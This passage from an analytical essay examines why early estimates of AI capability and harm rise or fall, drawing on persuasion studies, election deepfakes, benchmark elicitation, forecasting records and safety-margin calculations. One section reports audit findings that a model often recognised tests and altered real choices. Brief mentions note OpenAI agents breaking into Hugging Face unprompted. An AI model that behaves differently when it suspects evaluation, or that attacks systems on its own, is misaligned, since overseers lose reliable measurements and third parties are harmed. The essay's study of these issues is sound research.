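OpenAI's newer post-training increased persuasiveness as much as about 160 times more compute would, if the trend continues in a straight line (10^(3.5/1.59) ≈ 160). Picking the best replies also made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Personalizing arguments, which had caused much of the public worry, mattered least.

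Combining the best methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Persuasion depended instead on how many factual claims a model made.

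*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Earlier AI systems had been no more persuasive than people on average.

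The advantage came largely from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. This suggests AI's lead would be smaller in any setting where people won't read long replies.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The 2025 experiments had followed people for only a month and found that about 40% of the effect remained. The initial 12.9 points was a sound measurement, but using it to judge AI's lasting influence would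 have overestimated that influence several times over.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured AI's effect on both in 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, so researchers can't predict votes from the opinion scores, and estimates based on them could be too high or too low.

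### From experiments to the midterms

Survey results carry over poorly to real campaigns. The 2025 experiments also tested a 200-word written message. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, a difference of about three to three and a half points, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. Yet a review of 40 field experiments, cited by Simon and Altay, found that real campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. One reason is that people hold to a party more firmly than to a view on one policy. Survey participants are also paid for their attention, while voters can ignore an advertisement and hear the other side an hour later.

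Conversation may lose as much of its effect outside surveys, but nobody has yet run the large field experiment that would settle this. According to both large persuasion studies, an obstacle is that few people will choose to discuss politics with a machine for a quarter of an hour.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the November 2026 midterm elections. If they had all had conversations as persuasive as those in the experiments, average opinion among all adults would have moved by about one point immediately (8% of 12.9) and by 0.15 points months later (8% of 1.9). These estimated shifts are probably far too high, because most people ask chatbots for facts, such as the election date, and ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to persuade them. But exposure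 is growing. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports another survey, in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary.

AI-made political advertising arrived in large amounts in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The 2024 figure, about $50,000, was probably too low, given how few consultants admitted to using AI. But even if campaigns had spent 100 times that amount in 2024, the increase would still be 37-fold. The people who expected a flood of AI political content in 2024 were therefore wrong more about the date than about the amount, although much of what came was open campaign advertising rather than secret foreign propaganda.

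The advertisements had no obvious effect on the election results. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) also reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. These results are weak evidence by themselves, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and campaigns tend to attack the opponents they fear most. The field experiments on ordinary advertising are better evidence that the effect was small.

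### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

If a warning leads people to take precautions that work, the warning later looks like an overestimate. This may have happened with the PHP flaws in October 2026, and it could have happened in the 2024 elections. In February 2024, technology companies signed an agreement to fight deceptive AI content. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates, according to Clegg. That number does not show how many deceptions Meta prevented, because many of the requests were probably jokes and anyone turned away could try another generator.

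The best single case for deterrence is a telephone call that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with political consultants, influencers and others, also found that they tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

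Technology companies' precautions do not seem to be the main reason for the small numbers, because AI fakes were not more common where those precautions were weakest. Meta cannot read encrypted WhatsApp messages to filter them, yet AI appeared in only about 1% of the viral messages in India. Clegg noted that foreign operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards than Meta's, but fact-checkers who looked beyond Meta also found low shares. AI also had no visible effect on the results of the 2026 midterms, although spending on AI advertisements had soared and the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found serious gaps in chatbots' safeguards that year.

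This evidence suggests that filters and company policies explain only a small part of the gap between the fears and the outcome. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the law, which may well have deterred the most dangerous frauds, such as false voting instructions in the voice of someone voters trust. Researchers cannot measure that effect because they have no similar elections with and without the threat of prosecution to compare.

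Warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the 2024 campaign that real photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris's plane were fake. After months of hearing about deepfakes, people had a ready reason to reject a picture they disliked. A count of deepfakes would miss this case because the photographs were genuine. Politicians can exploit the same doubt to dismiss genuine evidence against them, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Walker (2026) reports that by September 2026 experts were worried that voters would doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

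## What pushed the estimates up and down

Four of the eight first assessments moved up and four moved down. The table gives a pair of figures for each, or a pair of verdicts where nobody published a figure.

| Case | Quantity | First estimate | Later estimate | Direction | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Hong Kong, 2003 | Deaths per identified case | 5.3% | 17.0% | Up | Correction |
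| Ebola, DR Congo, 2026 | Deaths per confirmed case | 11% | 49.5% | Up | Correction, perhaps some real change |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Deaths per confirmed case, later per infection | 2.0% | 0.02% | Down | Redefinition and correction |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Deaths per known case, later per infection | 3.4% | 0.5–1% | Down | Redefinition and correction |
| Autonomous software work | Length of task that the best model completes half the time | 110 minutes (o3) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | Up | Real growth |
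| Hacking | GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's simple memory tests | 0.05 | 1.00 | Up | Correction |
| Biological weapons | Help for novices | Chatbots will put pandemics within reach of many people | No significant help with laboratory work | Down | Redefinition |
| Propaganda | Effect on elections | A severe near-term threat | No large effect found | Down | Correction of a forecast |

Only the SARS estimate and the hacking score moved entirely because of better measurement of something that had not changed. The first software figure, 110 minutes, was about right for o3, so it was not an error. The biology row compares two different things, advice in a chat window and work at a laboratory bench.

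The directions also depend on which figures one picks. The hacking row would show a fall if it started with GPT-4's 87% success rate on a small set of published flaws and ended with the best agent's 13% on a broader set a year later. The Ebola row would show almost no change if it started from the outbreak's first report.

### Do ability estimates rise while harm estimates fall?

One hypothesis is that estimates of what AI models can do tend to rise, while estimates of the harm they will soon cause tend to fall. That would explain the AI rows, and much of the evidence fits. Better tools and prompts raised GPT-4o's score on school-level hacking puzzles from 31% to 93%. AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test at least five years earlier than experts expected. People feared mass misuse of GPT-2, elections overrun by deepfakes in 2024 and a wave of attacks on PHP websites in October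 2026, but researchers found nothing on that scale.

Early estimates of a model's ability may be too low because better elicitation can only raise them. Harm needs several things to go wrong together, and people who have just seen one of them may take the others for granted and overestimate the risk. Suppose a capable model exists, but harm also requires a person who wants to misuse it, safeguards that fail and a target with weak defences. If each of those three has an independent one-in-three chance, the chance of harm is 1 in 27.

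Several results don't fit this pattern, however. Estimates of ability fell when maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed automatic tests, and when METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons. Google's Project Zero also had to lower a hacking score it had already corrected. As for harm, Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July.

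Uplift is how much AI improves people's performance, which is different from what the AI can do alone or the harm it causes. Estimates of uplift have moved both up and down. In METR's trials, AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, though they had expected it to speed them up, but newer tools probably save them time.

The evidence is weaker for the part of the hypothesis about harm. Most of the warnings contained no number, so nobody can say how far the estimates fell. Most of the reassuring verdicts also came within a year or two of the warning, and harm takes time to happen and more time to count. The evidence supports the narrower claim that scores for a fixed model tend to rise when testers try harder, and that early warnings have tended to predict that harm would come sooner than it has, but it does not show that the harm will stay small.

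### Why first estimates come out too low

Weak elicitation explains the largest corrections to AI test scores, and small omissions can add up to a large error. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts with Claude Opus 4.6's published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and removes one advantage at a time. Using a weaker scaffold leaves 53% of the score, and taking away tools leaves 69% of the remainder. After nine such steps, the score is 9.9%. Even if each step left 90% of the score, only 39% would remain after all nine.

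The 9.9% is an illustration, not a measurement. Only three of the nine steps use direct comparisons on this test, and in those three the model changes along with the setting. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated the other six from related experiments and multiplied all nine as if they were independent, though one advantage can partly make up for the loss of another.

Short tests also make estimates too low. In hacking tests, a fixed token limit holds back new models more than old ones, so the underestimate can grow from year to year.

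Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to check whether it suspected a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

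The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect that suspecting a test has on the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, misbehaviour will look rarer than it is. But a model might also assume that a harmful act in a test has no real consequences, and do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it unlikely that the company's models have strong hidden abilities, but lists as limitations that those abilities may be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than the company believes. Until someone measures the effect, models' suspicion of being tested is a reason to be less certain about their behaviour, and probably to raise estimates of the risk somewhat.

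### How far published research lags behind the best models

A careful test of an old model can still mislead a reader who wants to know what AI can do now. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this problem is. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that had tested a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated how far the best model it tested scored below the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

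The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. About 17% of the papers tested the best available model, but in early 2026 the most common choice was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the tests. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

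The 3.52 figure requires no guess, but the papers behind it may not be typical. About 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of programming papers, and researchers who record the date may take more care to use a recent model. Some papers name only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead chose a version to match the date, the median fell to 9.01. The widening of the gap is better established than its size, because the gap widened with every assumed delay and on two other scales of ability.

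Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a study isn't necessarily wrong because it tested an older model. A correct score for GPT-4o is still correct after better models appear. They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested older models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. After allowing for field and year, the gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This counts against the idea that some studies are pessimistic about AI mainly because they tested old models.

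The error arises when someone reads a result about one model as a result about AI in general. Papers encourage this, since an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a whole. Even in the full text, only 21.2% of papers about models with an optional reasoning mode said whether the researchers had turned it on.

### Why first estimates come out too high

People are more likely to publish and repeat a demonstration that worked than one that failed. Suppose an AI attack succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and researchers publish 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Even if every report is accurate, readers will see 8 successes and 18 failures, a success rate of 31% instead of 10%.

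Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems from METR where a score of 1 matches a human expert's. The best AI score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025. But the tasks give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. So beating the experts on RE-Bench did not show that AI could take over their jobs.

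Announcing only statistically significant results can inflate first estimates even when every researcher is honest. Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, considers effects that are real but small. By chance, some studies overestimate such an effect and others underestimate it. A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so most of the announced results will come from studies that overestimated the effect.

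Ioannidis simulated this with odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 1.25 means the odds are 25% higher in one group than in the other.

| True odds ratio | People per group | Median odds ratio in significant studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 1.10 | 250 | 1.51 |
| 1.25 | 1,000 | 1.29 |
| 1.25 | 250 | 1.60 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 2.73 |

A 25% increase in the odds looks like a 173% increase with 50 people per group, but this overestimate nearly disappears with 1,000 per group.

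How researchers analyse their data can inflate results further. Ioannidis took one simulated data set of 250 people and varied whom he excluded, what he adjusted for and how he classified five doubtful observations. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. If researchers try several analyses and report the most impressive one, the published effect will be too large.

Many studies of AI uplift have been so small that selection for significance could inflate their estimates. In a study with 25 people in each group, marks out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the groups has to be about 1.1 points to be significant. If AI adds half a point, every significant result in its favour will be more than twice the true effect. But OpenAI and RAND published non-significant results on biological weapons in 2024, and Active Site did the same with its laboratory trial, so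 this selection did not inflate those estimates.

Ioannidis also describes cases where the first estimate of an effect is too small, including because of some kinds of measurement error and conflicts of interest that favour a small effect. AI developers have conflicts in both directions, since a company may want its model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators. A reader therefore can't tell which way to adjust a result just from knowing that the company tested its own model.

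### How far the comparison with outbreaks holds

Delay bias has a close counterpart in AI, because harm from a new model takes time to occur and be recorded while the number of people using such models keeps growing. Severe-case bias resembles the selection of striking demonstrations and incidents, because people notice successful attacks and overlook the many failed or trivial attempts.

The formula for delay bias also shows how quickly an AI measurement goes out of date. A quantity that doubles every *d* months will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) after *L* months. The length of software task that the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If six months pass between testing and publication, roughly the delay that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed, the factor is

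2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

When a paper that correctly reports a time horizon of two hours is published, the best model's horizon will therefore be about 5.7 hours. For someone who reads the paper a year later, the lag is 18 months and the best model's horizon is about 23 times the reported one. With the older doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.8 in the six months before publication. The calculation applies only to quantities that grow exponentially. A test score cannot exceed 100%, and nobody has shown that uplift or harm doubles on a regular schedule.

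The same factor came up in the example of a growing outbreak, but here it measures something different. The missing SARS deaths came from patients who were already in the count, so correcting for delay showed how deadly the disease had been all along. But the figure in the paper on the two-hour model was right, and the 5.7 hours belong to a newer model.

A pathogen's severity is usually fairly stable during an outbreak, though medical care can change a patient's chances. Estimates of it can therefore settle as more patients die or recover. But AI companies often replace a model before researchers have finished measuring it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone builds better scaffolding or invents a new kind of attack.

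AI also has no equivalent of the antibody surveys that eventually showed roughly how many people had caught swine flu or COVID-19 without entering the official counts. Researchers know a model's true abilities only in artificial cases, such as when they have hidden an ability behind a password. To estimate harm in the same way, they would need a random sample of everything people do with AI, including failed attacks and successful ones that nobody noticed. A company can sample conversations on its own service, but it cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers.

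Weak elicitation can only make a model's ability look smaller, and none of the disease biases is a close match for it. The nearest is a laboratory test that misses infections, but that can raise or lower the estimated death rate. Lipsitch and colleagues note that laboratory testing reduces severe-case bias if it finds milder cases, and increases it if doctors mostly test the very ill or if the test works better on them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, which has no parallel in testing for a virus.

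### Forecasts with known results

The eight cases cannot show how often first estimates are too low or too high, because they were chosen with hindsight. Scored forecasts are a fairer check, since the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. But they test something slightly different, because a forecaster can misjudge next year's models even if every measurement of this year's models is right.

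In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Four concerned AI scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts on AI 24.6%. They were furthest off on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

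The same people expected too much of climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general scepticism about technology. But the four AI results are not independent, since faster progress in language models could explain all of them. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so the errors don't show whose estimate of the risk from AI is closer to the truth.

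A later survey had more mixed results when Epoch AI compared its median forecasts with what happened. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. They expected fast progress, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
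|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
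| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The revenue result counts against the view that AI's effects on the world always fall short of expectations. Revenue is an indirect sign of harm, because it reflects how much people use AI, and many kinds of harm depend on that use. The survey's starting figure for revenue was a few months old, which explains a small part of the error.

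The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave a 65% chance of a rise for autonomy, 60% for hacking and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. However, a rating is a company's judgement, and the later laboratory trial shows that a judgement about uplift can differ greatly from a measurement of it. The forecast about persuasion could not be checked because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

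Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group also acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, because METR's trial with experienced programmers had not yet come out. The 65% figure covers only 2025, however, and by March 2026 Cotra had already found that her January forecast of AI's progress in software was much too low.

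The direction of the error seems to depend on both the forecaster and the subject. Superforecasters in 2022 underestimated AI, the 2025 survey respondents were close on most test scores, and *AI 2027* overestimated AI. Even within biology, experts underestimated AI on the written virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory trial.

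## Correcting an early estimate and acting on it

Someone who expects an estimate to rise on average should raise it now. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test, and better elicitation has later raised half of such scores by 20 points and left the other half unchanged. The later score will be 40% on average. That is already the best estimate of what the model can do, although 30% is still the correct record of the test. In general, a consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, each weighted by its probability:

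estimate now = expected value of the later estimate

If people followed this rule, they would remove any drift they could foresee, and only surprises would change their estimates.

The rule concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most common one. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance, about nine will never happen and their estimates will fall to zero, while about one will happen and its estimate will rise to 100%. Most of the warnings will look exaggerated afterwards, though the forecaster made no mistake.

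In AI testing, the size of the correction is harder to predict than its direction. For example, the tools that helped GPT-4 Turbo get a perfect score on Meta's simple hacking tests barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

The rule applies only to errors in measuring a system that already exists, so expecting next year's model to be stronger is no reason to raise the estimate for today's. A company preparing for next year's models needs a forecast, and should correct that for any foreseeable drift too. The UK AI Security Institute raised its forecasts of hacking ability repeatedly during 2026, and in December they were still too low. A forecaster in that position should consider making the next increase before new evidence makes it necessary. But a few increases in a row are weak evidence of bias, because they can easily happen by chance.

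### When uncertainty alone justifies action

Suppose testers put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1%, but the true figure is equally likely to be five times higher or five times lower. It is then either 5% or 0.2%, and its expected value is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 2.6%

If the company adds safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 2%, it should add them here, even though the reading is only 1%. The reading could be too low or too high by a factor of five, but an error in the low direction is larger in percentage points. If the true chance is 5%, the company has missed four points of risk, and if it is 0.2%, the company has overestimated the risk by only 0.8 points.

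Greater uncertainty increases this effect. If the true figure is equally likely to be *k* times higher or *k* times lower than the estimate, the expected value is the estimate multiplied by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2. This multiplier is 1.25 when *k* is 2 and about 5 when *k* is 10. For an estimate of 1%, the expected value passes the 2% threshold once *k* exceeds about 3.7. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025 when it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

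The calculation is weak because it assumes that 5% and 0.2% are equally likely, which does not follow from the test erring equally often in both directions. Suppose that nine out of ten dangers of this kind have a true chance of 0.2% and one in ten has a chance of 5%, and that the test gives a reading of 1% equally often for both. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.68%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the company should not add the safeguards. To reach the threshold, the 5% figure must have a probability of at least 37.5%.

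Reporting only alarming results can mislead people in the same way. If 100 systems each have a true risk of 0.2%, a test that is equally likely to read five times too high or five times too low will put about 50 of them at 1% and the others at 0.04%. If newspapers report only the 1% readings, every figure the public sees will be five times too high. Uncertainty therefore justifies action only if there is an independent reason to take the higher value seriously. Insurers can find such a reason in long records of similar accidents, but new AI systems have no such records.

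### Setting the threshold and deciding when to wait

The 2% threshold is right only for certain costs. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a share *s* of that loss. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

If safeguards cost $20 million and would completely prevent a loss of $1 billion, their expected benefit exceeds their cost when the probability of the loss is above 2%. If they would prevent only half the loss, that threshold is 4%. If the loss would be $10 billion and they would prevent all of it, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

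It can still be better to wait for more evidence than to act as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. Take the same $20 million safeguards and $1 billion loss, with the yearly risk again equally likely to be 5% or 0.2%. Suppose another test would reveal which figure is right. The company could run it first and add the safeguards only if the risk is high. The table shows the expected cost of the safeguards and losses over a year. In the first column, the risk is spread evenly over the year. In the second, it starts at the same monthly rate but doubles every four months.

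| Choice | Steady risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $26 million | $87.5 million |
| Add safeguards at once | $20 million | $20 million |
| Test for three months, then decide | $17.3 million | $21.6 million |
| Test for six months, then decide | $23.5 million | $35.3 million |

If the risk is steady, a three-month test is worth the wait because there is a 50% chance that the company will not need the safeguards, but a six-month test leaves the company exposed for too long. If the risk is growing, even the three-month test is worse than acting at once.

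The example assumes that the test is always right and that the company cannot recover any of the $20 million. If the company could cancel the safeguards and save part of the cost, it would often do better to add them first and test afterwards.

### Safety margins

Companies usually have a test score, not a probability they can put into this formula. They can allow for error with a safety margin, tightening precautions before the score reaches the level they consider dangerous. In 2024, METR proposed basing the margin on how much later improvements raise an existing model's score. Based on its GPT-4 results, the margin would be 8 percentage points if testers start with a well-trained version and 33 if they start with the raw model, so the right margin depends on how thorough the first test was.

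A margin must also cover growth in capability before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for new tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

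Suppose a company decides that a model able to do 40-hour software tasks would be dangerous. If time horizons double every four months and the company tests every six months, the horizon could grow 2.8-fold between tests. Systematic errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could also make the measured horizon 2.3 times too short. To allow for both, the company should act when the measured horizon reaches about 6 hours (40 ÷ 2.8 ÷ 2.3). If it tests every three months, it can wait until the measured horizon reaches about 10 hours. Without a margin, it might not notice the danger, because in May 2026 METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

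If the measurement was right, a large margin also makes the company take the precautions almost eleven months too early, because a model with a 6-hour horizon needs that much more progress to reach 40 hours.

A low test score justifies less caution only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model always fails the test. If weak elicitation makes a dangerous model fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance of danger to only about 11%. If the testers fine-tune the model and give it good tools, so that a dangerous model would fail only one time in 20, a failure lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

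Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the stronger kind of test by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible. Even with such a test, a developer needs a larger safety margin for a model that people can download than for one it can retest and withdraw. A low score is also not reassuring if the test measures the wrong thing. A test of hacking skill, for example, doesn't measure whether a model will launch an unprompted attack like the one on Hugging Face.

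### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had, without waiting for an incident, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he gives two main reasons for the delay, which are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

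According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic would extend its training delay if necessary. It had also paused model launches and given outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

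In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable".

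The six-week training delay may gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

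The waiting periods would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The longer estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

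Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can be a large share of a company's lead and still make little difference to when someone builds a dangerous system. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to improve Anthropic's security. If that security is much better in January, the delay may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

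Some critics want far more than a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. A commenter below StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway, and the announcement alone is not enough to tell.

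### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Precautions can also come too soon. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Sencer and Millar both worked on the programme at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which Sencer directed. The expected pandemic never came. But some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December.

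Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put the rate of the syndrome at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million unvaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million.

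Even a fairly low probability of a pandemic could justify these costs. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Suppose the programme cost $224 million in all and would have halved such losses. It was then worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic like 1968's was above 11.5%, or the chance of one like 1957's was above 6.4%. This leaves out the deaths the vaccine may have caused, but the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and the 1957 pandemic about 70,000.

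The officials never gave a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) write in *Reflections*, the closing part of their study of the affair, that Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were proud of refusing to give one. The two officials thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a judgement they could not call scientific. President Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. No later evidence could clearly contradict that, so he had no grounds for changing course in the summer.

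Such evidence did arrive. Researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease would be mild.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise the officials for combining two decisions with different deadlines. The officials had to order the vaccine quickly because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon have slaughtered the roosters, which would have delayed production by months. But the decision to inject people could have waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine.

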